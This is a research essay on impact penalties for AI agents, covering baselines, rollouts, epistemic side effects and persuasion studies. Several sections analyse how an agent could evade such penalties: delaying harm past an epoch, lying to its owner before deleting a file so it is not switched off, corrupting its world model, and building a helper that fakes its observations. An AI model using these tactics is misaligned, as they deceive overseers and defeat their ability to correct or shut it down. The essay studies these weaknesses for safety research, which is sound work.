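
The designers have to choose how long the simulated wait should be. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single moment, time step 9, which would miss a vase that falls later if the agent could still catch it at that point. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over every possible wait:

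RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γ^k · V(sₖ)

Here V is attainable utility, sₖ is the state after k no-ops starting from s, and k runs from 0 upwards. The penalty is the difference between this average after the action and after the no-op. If the vase breaks after two no-ops, the penalty is 98. If the belt is longer and the vase breaks after 500, the penalty is 0.66, so discounting shrinks the penalty for late effects here as well.

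Rollouts also fix the model-free agent's 2019 failure on the off-switch test. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the one-step penalty is only 1. In a rollout, the agent that keeps waiting gets switched off and can earn no more auxiliary reward, so the penalty rises to about 250.

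Rollouts extend further ahead, but an effect still has to change some auxiliary value to be registered. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post, considers an agent that builds a *subagent*, a second system that acts on its behalf, and then does nothing itself. A commenter replied that rollouts would register the subagent's later actions if they earned some auxiliary reward. In the example under discussion, the auxiliary reward was for the agent itself pressing a red button, so the subagent's actions could not earn it. The commenter suggested adding a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. For an agent with a camera, that works only if those states look different on camera.

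### Beware of Dog

Rollouts require a model or simulator of the environment, but Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the early AUP experiments, doesn't use one. It learns a table in which each entry gives the value of taking one action and then acting optimally. The table has no entry for taking an action and then waiting for nine steps, so a Q-learning agent can't compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

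*Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the difference with a gridworld called Beware of Dog, in which the agent must cross a dog's path to reach its goal without running over the dog. A planning agent with a simulator predicts that it would hit the dog if it stepped into the path and stopped, so the step gets a large penalty even if the agent plans to keep walking. The agent therefore delays crossing until near the end of its plan, when the simulation no longer includes any waiting time after the step in which it could hit the dog. In the Q-learning version, each value assumes that the agent acts optimally right after stepping into the path, so the comparison leaves out the danger of stopping there.

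Turner counts this caution as an advantage, because people can switch the agent off halfway through a plan without causing an accident. But it also discourages many sensible plans. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that may jump in a rollout but can't prepare its landing.

A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an impact penalty uses doing nothing as its baseline, the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Turner replies that the rollout needs a better default than doing nothing. Following the road is an obvious candidate, and Lindner and colleagues suggest the agent's current policy. But Krakovna and colleagues doubt that designers can define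 a default like following the road without referring to the task, which would make the penalty less general-purpose and so less appealing.

### Penalizing late effects without discouraging repairs

Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline from Turner and colleagues in a 2019 revision of their paper. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna said she no longer thought it was a good choice. Her main example is an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may come in and knock things over.

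Suppose an agent opens a door, and an hour later the wind will come through it and break a vase. With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, but it adds a second penalty of about the same size because AUP penalizes changes in either direction. The agent's total penalty would be roughly twice as large for closing the door as for letting the vase break.

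The inaction baseline gets this case right, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had done nothing all day. But it is the same baseline that led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna's trade-off is that a baseline which encourages an agent to undo its harmful late effects also encourages it to undo the good it was supposed to do. None of the three baselines handles every case:

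| Baseline | Takes the human's sushi away | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | Has a reason to close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction | no | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | no | no | no |
| What people want | no | no | yes |

Krakovna's solution is to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to preserve the good effects. If the agent earned a reward for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it would lose reward by breaking the vase afterwards. Daniel Filan, the AXRP host, objected that the benefits of a useful task are often too spread out to list. Designers who ask for a cancer cure would have to reward everything patients do with their extra years, or the agent might have a reason to undo the cure. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer. She also noted that the longer an agent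 operates, the less its surroundings resemble a world in which it never acted.

Lindner and colleagues add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects of keeping the task complete. Some tasks have no completed state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to use a causal graph of the environment to work out which effects follow from the goal, and protect only those. This seems the most principled approach, but someone has to supply the graph, and they don't offer a version for tasks without a clear goal state.

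In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares the result with that of doing nothing for the same period. This gives the agent a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to reverse something it did years ago that people now rely on. The compromise still misses any harm that appears after the period ends.

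None of these baselines gives the agent a reason to shut the door if no auxiliary value depends on the vase.

### Impact shunting

A cutoff in time can also let an agent evade the penalty. The 2018 version of AUP measures impact within an *epoch*, a fixed period after which the accounting starts again. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes *impact shunting*, in which an agent delays an impact until after the epoch, for example by putting the destructive part of its plan on a timer. Discounting creates a milder version of the same incentive, even without a cutoff. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying damage from step 20 to step 500 makes its penalty about 125 times smaller.

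Turner's reply is *intent verification*, an extra penalty on any action that doesn't make the agent's goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Setting a timer doesn't help with the task, so it would fail this test. Turner admits that the test depends on dividing behaviour into small enough actions. An action as broad as "go to the store and buy food" could both advance the task and set the timer. In that case he would allow only the actions that an agent with no impact penalty would choose, and stop when their impact becomes too large.

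Intent verification is a reasonable way to address deliberate delay, but much late damage isn't deliberate. Suppose a robot mends a shelf with cheap glue that will fail in a year. Every step advances the task, and an agent without a penalty would use the same glue, so intent verification doesn't flag the repair.

Turner also lists a related flaw that does not depend on a timer. As the end of the epoch approaches, the penalty covers less and less of the future, so an agent may wait and do the damaging part last. He suggests using long epochs and having people commit to shutting down any agent that sits idle for a long time and then starts acting. He leaves open how far anyone should trust this approach.

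### Butterfly effects

Some late effects are impossible to foresee. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger slightly changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. If an agent were penalized for every such consequence, it could hardly do anything. Lindner and colleagues expect that designers will have to choose between an agent that never acts and a λ too low to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it can trace more of the consequences of ordinary movement.

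Ignoring butterfly effects may be worse. On AXRP, Krakovna said that an agent could then have an incentive to use them to get what it wants. In the case she discussed, an agent gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, although Charlie wants biscuits, because it has worked out that this will change how Charlie votes. She tentatively suggested training agents to act in ways people can understand. An agent that had to explain the apricots would have less opportunity to influence the vote this way. She didn't know whether this would work, and said that nobody had a good definition of butterfly effects.

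Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of single simulated futures. Any movement by the agent may replace one storm with another, but it usually doesn't change the probability of a hurricane. As of 2021, they knew of no working implementation.

Attainable utility already does part of this, because it is an expected value. If an agent can't tell whether lifting a finger makes a hurricane more or less likely, the expected values stay the same and the penalty is zero. If the agent knew how to steer the hurricane, the expected values would differ. This partly resolves Krakovna's dilemma, since an agent can't deliberately exploit an effect that it can't predict. But the agent might predict an effect that its overseers can't, and the penalty registers that effect only if it affects an auxiliary goal, which Charlie's vote probably wouldn't. Naiff and Goel also warn that calculating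 the penalty from an agent's own world model gives the agent a reason to corrupt the model so that its actions appear to have less impact.

### When the agent learns its real goal later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli's *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) sets out the mathematics of the game in Turner's thesis, where a human reveals the agent's objective only later. The paper calls this a *delayed specification assistance game*. One of its examples is an Uber driver without a passenger, who doesn't yet know where the next trip will go and does best to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

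Suppose the human reveals the objective at step T. Until then, the agent can only pursue the average of the objectives it considers possible, and afterwards it can pursue the right one. It should therefore choose the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t · R̄(s_t, a_t) + γ^T · E[V_θ(s_T)]

The sum covers the steps before T, and R̄ is the average reward. V_θ(s_T) is the most the agent can still attain for objective θ from the state it has reached, and E averages this over the possible objectives. The first term measures how well the agent does on its current best guess about its task, and the second measures its ability to serve whatever the human turns out to want.

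Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner will ask for flowers in the vase at step 20, a request worth 100 if the robot can fulfil it. With a discount factor of 0.99, breaking the vase now reduces the robot's expected return by 0.1 × 100 × 0.82, or about 8.2. The robot should break the vase only if the shortcut gains more than that. This calculation doesn't depend on the robot's camera, because the objective is about the vase itself rather than images of it. The model therefore gives a reason to preserve the agent's ability to pursue goals people might actually have, and random goals over camera frames are at best a stand-in for those.

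The calculation assumes that the robot knows where the vase is and what will break it. In the game, the agent observes all of the state except the human's objective. If the robot couldn't observe the vase, it would have to multiply the 8.2 by its estimate of the chance that its action breaks something, and the result would be zero if it had never considered that possibility.

The formula also contains no comparison with doing nothing. Krakovna warned on AXRP that rewarding an agent for its ability to perform future tasks can make it take the sushi away from the human to keep its options open. Whether this happens in the delayed-specification game depends on which objectives the agent considers possible. If it thinks the human probably wants to eat the sushi, taking the sushi lowers the average reward.

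Naiff and Goel call for work on a harder setting, in which the agent knows neither the state nor the rules of the environment and has only an imperfect model that predicts its next observation from earlier ones. They ask whether an agent could learn a measure of impact from human data in this setting, and how the measure would change as the agent's model improved. The measure they describe takes two sequences of observations as input. Two futures with the same observations would therefore get the same score, however well the agent learned the measure, even if a vase was broken in only one of them.

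## Changes in what other agents know and believe

An agent can also do harm without damaging anything, by changing what people know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an *epistemic effect* as a change that a sequence of actions causes in an agent's knowledge or beliefs. It is an *epistemic side effect* if the actor's objective did not explicitly include it. The affected agent can be a person or a machine, and can be the actor itself. For example, a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder no longer knows exactly where they are.

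### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

An AI system can create a false belief by giving someone wrong information, or by doing something that an onlooker misinterprets. It can also create one by changing the world without telling anyone. If a robot throws out a chocolate cake that its owner was saving for after dinner, the owner still expects to eat it.

A system can create *ignorance* by moving someone's things to a place they don't know about or by changing their password. The same action can cause a false belief first and ignorance later. If the system moves someone's dishes, that person wrongly believes the dishes are still in the cupboard, and after finding it empty, doesn't know where they are.

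True beliefs can be harmful too. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, Bob wrongly believes during a pandemic that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, so he goes and gets infected. Correcting his first mistake made the second one harmful, because believing the mall was closed had kept him at home.

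The cake example also shows how someone can lose knowledge without changing their mind. Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true. The owner knew there was a cake in the fridge and still believes it, but no longer knows it because the cake is no longer there.

A system that only monitored people's beliefs for changes would therefore miss the loss. Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding a robot for keeping a human's belief stable, but Klassen and colleagues point out that this may be undesirable when the world is changing. A robot with that reward would do best to throw out the cake without telling the person.

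### Why rewards and penalties miss beliefs

Reward functions normally depend on the state of the environment, such as where the dishes are, and not on what anyone believes about it. In principle, designers could treat beliefs as part of the state, but they would still need a way to find out what those beliefs are. A false belief about where the dishes are has no visible consequences until somebody opens the wrong cupboard, and the robot may not be there to see that happen.

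McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because people can see a broken vase and respond to it, but can't inspect each other's beliefs. In her example, a passenger tells a driver to turn right. The driver wrongly infers that the passenger has checked for cyclists, and hits one.

Better sensors would not be enough to fix an attainable-utility penalty. Suppose a robot can see the whole kitchen, including inside the cupboards, and moves the dishes from one cupboard to the other. If its auxiliary rewards depend on where the dishes are, the penalty registers the move. A human who was out of the room will have to search for the dishes, while one who watched will know where they are, but the penalty is the same in both cases unless the human's belief later affects what the robot can attain.

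### Rewarding the robot for the human's prospects

Klassen and colleagues address this problem by giving the robot an extra reward for how well the human can expect to do afterwards. This extends *Be Considerate*, their earlier method for physical side effects, to humans who can't observe everything. The robot observes the whole state and acts first, then the human acts with only partial information.

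Until its last step, the robot receives its ordinary reward r multiplied by a weight α₁. On the last step it receives

α₁ · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s_{t+1})]

Here s_{t+1} is the state the robot leaves behind, and h is the history of what the human observed while the robot was acting. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from then on. The robot doesn't know what the human wants or how the human will pursue it, so E averages over the value functions the robot considers possible. The weight α₂ determines how much the human's expected reward counts.

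The history h determines what the human will do, and the state s determines what happens as a result. If Bob's assistant used this reward, h would include the message about the mall and s would include the pandemic. The message would lower V(h, s) even though it was true.

The robot can also increase its reward by making the human better off. Designers who only want to discourage harm can cap the extra term at what the human could have expected in the starting state, before observing anything.

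### Why a state has no value of its own

Basing the robot's reward on V(s), the value of the final state for the human, would be simpler. But *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves that V(s) is generally not well defined when an agent can't observe the whole state. The agent's next action depends on what it has seen, and the state doesn't include that.

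One of their test environments, Heaven-Hell, illustrates the problem. An agent stands at a fork where one branch leads to heaven and the other to hell, and it can find out which is which by visiting a priest. The state is the same whether or not the agent has visited him, but the agent's prospects are much better if it has. Similarly, a given arrangement of dishes is worth more to a human who saw the robot put them there.

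Simply averaging over all the histories that could have led to the state, weighted by their probabilities, doesn't fix this. The state doesn't show how much time has passed, so the average would have to cover histories of every length, but the model defines a history's probability only at a particular time and so provides no weights for that average. Designers could define a separate value for each time step, but the agent would then have more to learn.

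V(s) exists in some special cases, for instance if the agent reacts only to its latest observation and that observation depends only on the current state. Even then, it is generally a biased estimate of a history's value. Baisero and Amato prove this with two histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs about the state but lead it to act differently. The two histories have different true values, but averaging V(s) over the same beliefs gives the same number for both.

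V(h, s) avoids both problems. It is always well defined, and averaging it over the states possible given a history produces the correct value for that history. Baisero and Amato compared training methods on eight navigation tasks. Training with state values alone was competitive on only one. Training with V(h, s) was the only method that solved the two Heaven-Hell tasks.

### The kitchen experiment

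Klassen and colleagues tested their method in a small gridworld kitchen with an oven, a fridge and two cupboards, one in the corner and one on the right. The robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then the human comes in to do something else. The human doesn't see what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. The robot and the human each lose 1 point for every action they take.

The robot learned its policy by Q-learning, with γ = 1, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 4.01. With these weights, it will take up to four extra steps to save the human one step. The researchers compared it with two baseline robots. One had only its ordinary reward, and the other also had the added reward but calculated it as though the human could see everything.

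In cases A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand cupboard. The robot needs both for cooking and can leave each in either cupboard. It considers the human equally likely to want the utensils or the dishes. The human first looks for the item in its original cupboard.

The robot with the proposed reward takes four extra steps to put everything back where it found it. The unmodified robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker. The robot that assumes full observability leaves everything in the right cupboard, which a human could reach in fewer steps if they knew where things were.

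- **Case A:** the human wants the dishes, and checks the other cupboard if the first one doesn't have them.
- **Case B:** the human wants the utensils, and searches in the same way.
- **Case C:** the human wants the dishes but will check only one cupboard, which the robot doesn't know.
- **Case D:** the floor is wet. The human can't see this but can see a "Wet Floor" sign, which falls over if the robot takes the shortest route. Slipping costs the human 10 points.
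- **Case E:** the right cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human sees the food but not that it has expired, and eats it. This costs 3 points in time and 5 for getting sick.

The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot's behaviour.

| Robot's reward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unmodified | −7 | 0 | task failed | −10 | −8 |
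| Assumes the human sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

In case D, the robot with the proposed reward takes two extra steps to walk around the sign. The robot that assumes full observability knocks it over, because a human who could see the wet floor wouldn't need a sign. The same assumption presumably explains its failure in case E, since a human who sees everything would know the food had expired. The robot with the proposed reward closes the cupboard.

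The zeros for the full-observability robot in cases A and C are partly due to luck, because it moved the utensils and the human happened to want the dishes. If the human in case C had wanted the utensils, this robot would also have caused the task to fail.

Case C is the most encouraging result for the proposed method. The robot was wrong about how the human would search, but putting things back works for either kind of human. But the experiment is more a demonstration than a test, because the researchers designed the cases to illustrate the method's properties.

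### What the method still leaves out

The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and computed the relevant values from them. A real robot would have to learn what people want and how they behave. Klassen and colleagues suggest it might do this through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

Errors in the robot's estimates could easily bring the harm back. In case A, the robot gains 4 points by leaving the dishes in the corner, while a human who wants them loses 7. The robot's reward counts that loss as about 28, so the robot puts the dishes back only if it thinks the chance that the human will want them is more than about one in seven.

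The robot also observes the entire state. If the robot in case D hadn't noticed that the floor was wet, it would have had no reason to protect the sign. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop version of the paper, acknowledges work on the problem that an agent may be unable to observe its own side effects.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that a false belief reduces the robot's reward only if it leads the human to do worse. If the robot kept the human off the wet floor by inventing a spider infestation, it would get the same reward as if it had left the sign standing, provided the human took the same detour. Some people would object to the lie even if it worked. Others accept some false beliefs, and Klassen and colleagues mention parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy.

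Case E raises a related concern because the robot protects the human by hiding the food instead of explaining that it has expired. The workshop version warns that systems managing people's mental states could become oppressive, like a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, represent beliefs explicitly, so designers can target false ones directly. Their planner must achieve a goal and also tries to satisfy weighted preferences about what other agents believe. A "truth" preference is satisfied when an agent holds a particular correct belief, and a "misconception" preference when it holds a particular false one. A designer could give misconception preferences a negative weight, so that the planner would favor plans that avoid those false beliefs.

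The researchers tested the planner on puzzles in which agents move around and make announcements that may be false. One of the largest puzzles had eight agents besides the planner's own. Given only the goal, the planner found a 7-step plan. When it was also set to maximize correct beliefs, it found a 32-step plan that produced 60 of 64 possible correct beliefs. When it was set to maximize misconceptions instead, it found a 27-step plan that produced 52 of a possible 64. So a planner that can protect people's beliefs can also find ways to mislead them, a risk that the 2022 workshop paper had acknowledged for techniques of this kind.

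This approach also needs an accurate account of how people form beliefs. In many formal models, people believe everything that follows logically from their other beliefs, but real people forget things and contradict themselves. In 2023, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggested that designers might eventually ask a language model what people would believe in a given situation.

### Overseers' beliefs and the chance of shutdown

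Turner's 2018 argument about disapproval offers another way for an impact penalty to register beliefs, without a model of anybody's mind. What people believe about an agent can affect whether they switch it off, and so what it can attain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes strengthening this effect by having people commit to leaving the agent on until the epoch ends, a failsafe activates or they see bad behaviour.

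The argument covers only beliefs that affect whether someone uses the off-switch. The penalty registers the owner's false belief about the cake only if learning the truth might lead the owner to shut down the robot. It probably doesn't register a stranger's false belief about an election.

The agent can also reduce its penalty by hiding what it has done from its overseers. Turner lists *concealment* among the tactics that game the penalty, because it reduces the impact of people's reactions to the agent's plans.

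Suppose an auxiliary reward makes staying switched on worth 100, with no discounting. The agent can finish its task sooner by deleting a file its owner needs. If it does, there is a 50% chance the owner will work out what happened and switch the agent off. That chance falls to 2% if the agent falsely says, before or after the deletion, that the disk is failing. The table gives the total penalty before multiplying by λ, with a rollout long enough for the owner to find out.

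| What the agent does | One-step comparison | Comparison with a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file and says nothing | 2 | 50 |
| Deletes the file, then lies | 2 | 98 |
| Lies, then deletes the file | 2 | 2 |

The one-step comparison assumes that the agent will act as well as possible after the deletion, which here includes lying. The penalty for the deletion is therefore only 2, even if the agent never lies. Lying afterwards adds no further penalty as long as the agent could have told the same lie a step later.

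With a rollout, the deletion alone carries a penalty of 50. Lying afterwards raises attainable utility from 50 to 98, which adds 48 to the penalty and so discourages a cover-up. But if the agent lies before the deletion, the lie carries no penalty, because the owner has no reason to switch the agent off yet, and the penalty for the deletion falls to 2. Turner calls this kind of tactic *ex ante offsetting*.

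Turner proposes to fix both tactics with intent verification, the extra penalty on actions that don't make the agent's goal more attainable. The lie might well pass this test, because an agent that gets switched off can't finish its task, so a lie that prevents shutdown makes the task more attainable. It also doesn't help to allow only the actions that an agent without an impact penalty would choose, because that agent would have the same reason to lie.

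The penalty can also discourage an agent from being open about good work. If the owner might switch the agent off but would keep it running after seeing a good result, revealing that result raises the agent's attainable utility and is therefore penalized.

### Persuasion and wrong answers at scale

AI systems already change many people's beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points relative to a control group.

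The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. These models are now fairly old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

The change in political opinion was not a side effect by Klassen and colleagues' definition, because the researchers had asked for it. But the models also made many factual claims, and nobody had asked for false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy they tried. With this instruction, the March 2025 version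 of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Any false beliefs people took from these claims were epistemic side effects.

The models observed very little of this. They received the participant's messages and, in some conditions, the participant's initial rating and reasons for it. Participants gave their second rating after the conversation had ended and another a month later, so the models could observe neither. A penalty computed from a model's observations would be zero for any change of opinion that didn't affect which observations the model could later bring about.

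However, a system with the right training can partly predict belief change. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 more conversations to train a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, this model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. The method made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Designers could in principle use such a predictor to keep an agent from changing people's opinions, but they would first need survey data on the opinions they wanted to protect.

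Wrong answers to ordinary questions are a clearer case of an epistemic side effect, because no one wants them. Shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In a Pew survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them.

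Suppose a chatbot gives someone the wrong registration deadline. The person says thank you, closes the window and later finds it is too late to register. The chatbot would probably have received the same thank-you for the correct date. Unless the person comes back to complain, its later observations are the same in both cases.

A reward based on V(h, s) could register this harm, since h would include the wrong date and s the real deadline. But if the chatbot itself believes the wrong date, it would use that date to calculate the person's prospects and find nothing wrong with its answer. The planner with explicit preferences about beliefs has the same weakness, because it counts a belief as a misconception only if it believes otherwise. To catch honest mistakes, designers would need to calculate the reward using a source with the right date.

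## Control over what the agent and others get to see

An *information channel* is any route by which an agent or a person learns about the world, and controlling one is a form of power. A chatbot that gives one voter the wrong registration deadline creates one false belief, but one that chooses which election notices a whole city receives influences every belief people form from those notices, including beliefs about issues that haven't come up yet. Attainable-utility penalties are supposed to register gains in power, but they often miss this kind. The agent's own channel is a special case because designers compute the penalty from what comes through it.

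### Observational wireheading

*Wireheading* means tampering with one's own inputs or reward signal instead of achieving what the signal stands for. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes *observational wireheading*, a version that targets the penalty. The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that match that goal, so every auxiliary goal stays exactly as attainable as before. The agent can then pursue its main goal without the penalty restraining it.

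In the earlier door-light example, a colleague turned the light on half the time when asked, so the agent could attain a total of 5. If the agent took over the building, it could switch the light on itself, raising the attainable total to 10 and incurring a penalty of 5. Suppose the agent first fits its camera with a device that takes over whenever the agent tries to get the light on. Half the time, the device shows a lit door from then on, and the other half it shows a dark one. The agent can now attain 5 both before and after taking over the building, so the takeover carries no penalty. This works only if the agent can't remove the device later, since it could then attain 10 by removing it.

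### Armstrong's construction

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this kind of trick in a proof about Turner's idealized penalty, which weights every computable utility function over histories by its simplicity. The zero-penalty result doesn't directly apply to this penalty, because a history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Some utility function gives a high score to any history that begins with a blink, so even a pointless blink can change some attainable utility. Armstrong argued that an action that remakes the world can get about the same penalty as the blink.

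1. On its first turn, the agent can do nothing, blink or build a helper. Blinking has exactly the same effects as doing nothing. After the first turn, all three actions have the same effects.
2. The helper makes sure that the agent's future observations have the same probabilities as if the agent had done nothing. Otherwise, it maximizes the agent's main goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world.
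3. Take any history that begins with "build" and change the first action to "blink", or the other way round. Every utility function u then has a twin u′, which gives each history the score that u gives to the changed version. The twin of u′ is u, so the swap rearranges the set of utility functions without adding or removing any.
4. A program for u becomes a program for u′ if the names of the two actions are exchanged. The twins are therefore about equally simple and have about the same weight.
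5. Since observations are equally likely after building and blinking, u can attain after building exactly what u′ can attain after blinking. The swap doesn't affect histories that begin with doing nothing. So u adds about as much to the penalty for building as u′ adds to the penalty for blinking.

Adding up all the functions gives about the same total for both actions. The same pairing works for the penalties on later turns.

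Suppose u is the agent's best guess at the number of paperclips, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent knows what the helper does, so u is high after the agent builds it, even though the observations look normal. The twin u′ is high after the agent blinks, so it is a very poor estimate of the number of paperclips, but it is hardly more complicated than u. The penalty therefore penalizes the agent both for building the helper and for blinking, although only building the helper leads to a large number of paperclips.

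Step 4 is only approximate. Each extra bit of program length halves a function's weight, so if swapping the names took ten bits, the two penalties could differ by a factor of about 1,000. But that factor doesn't depend on what the helper does, so the penalty still can't grow in proportion to the damage. If the actions are numbers 5 and 6 on a list, the difference should be small.

The most demanding assumption is that the helper can fake the agent's observations perfectly and indefinitely. The helper would find this very hard if the agent were a robot walking around a city, but much easier if the agent only received text.

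Armstrong suggested that auxiliary goals about the world itself would avoid the problem, but they would also make the method much like his earlier proposal, which tracks a long list of chosen facts about the world.

### The dispute over intent verification

Turner replied that this was observational wireheading, which Daniel Demski had proposed to him that summer. He said it seemed to be prevented by intent verification, which adds a penalty of 1.01 for each action that doesn't advance the main goal. The main goal is worth at most 1, and an agent that never acts can't score below 0, so a single such action makes a plan worse than doing nothing. Turner argued that building the helper would take many small actions, some of which would only serve to get around the impact penalty.

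If designers can't break the agent's actions down that far, Turner thinks his fallback of allowing only what an unpenalized agent would do should exclude the helper. An unpenalized agent would take over the world directly, which carries a large ordinary penalty, rather than waste resources on fake observations.

Armstrong objected that the test can't distinguish evasion from caution. A robot that walks around a baby on its way to make coffee sacrifices a little of its coffee goal to avoid the baby. If designers break its plan into small enough actions, some of those actions will make the coffee goal less attainable. Turner answered that the test compares each action with doing nothing, not with the best action, so making one paperclip counts as better than making none. He added that a robot that crushes a baby might get switched off, which would also stop it from making coffee.

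Armstrong pointed out that if crushing the baby leads to shutdown, then not crushing it is the best way to make coffee. He also imagined a paperclip machine that prompts the agent to confirm that it wants only one paperclip. Confirming results in fewer paperclips, but it is what a low-impact agent should do.

Turner's test doesn't clearly catch Armstrong's original example, in which building the helper is a single action, though he is right that an action can be better than nothing without being optimal. Building the helper serves the main goal because the helper goes on to make paperclips. The fallback rules it out only if an unpenalized agent would choose something else. If a helper is the best way to make paperclips and the fake observations take almost no resources, the plans with and without them are worth nearly the same, and a small error in the agent's estimates could lead the test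 to accept the deceptive plan.

The test may also be too strict. Another commenter noted that in a fully predictable world, starting a plan now is no better than starting it a step later, so the agent would have to wait until the last moment. Turner agreed, but expected such situations to be uncommon.

In 2020, Turner accepted that a very capable agent could limit its measured power while its real power grew. He proposed using the main reward as the only auxiliary reward, so that the measure would register any gain in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal. Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent builds a helper that will restrain the agent for one turn if completed on schedule, but not if completed a turn late. The lost turn cancels the advantage of building without a pause, so each step of construction looks no better than waiting. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing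 and the helper pursues the goal freely.

Armstrong concluded that an agent can undermine the penalty whenever it can restrict its own future actions. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so. More recent work has focused on other weaknesses. Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method: the cost of computing the auxiliary values, the lack of a principled way to choose λ, and the lack of any guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety limit.

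### Persuading a judge with honest evidence

An agent that controls other people's information can influence them without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, including which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

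The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the guilty 30% if a test reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with a test that is positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people test positive. A positive result means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60.

| Test | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
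|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge reasons perfectly and hears nothing false, but gets no more verdicts right than with no evidence. A rule against lying wouldn't prevent this. One of the five objectives in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an assistant 1 point if all its statements are true and −1 otherwise, and the prosecutor's reports would earn the point.

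Suppose an AI agent works in a crime lab whose test reveals the truth in every case. The agent can take over the choice of tests for the next 100 cases. Its only feature is the number of convictions, and later rewards aren't discounted. If it doesn't take over, the expected number of convictions is 30 whatever it does. If it takes over, it can make the expected number anything from 0 to 60, with useless tests giving 0. The highest expected reward it can get therefore rises from 30 to 60 for an auxiliary reward that counts convictions, and from 70 to 100 for one that counts acquittals, so both register a change of 30.

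Falsifying one defendant's result could change the expected number of convictions by at most 1. So if verdicts are among the features, the penalty reflects the difference between changing one belief and controlling a channel. If verdicts are not among the features and don't affect any of them, taking over the lab carries no penalty, even if it sends 30 innocent people to prison.

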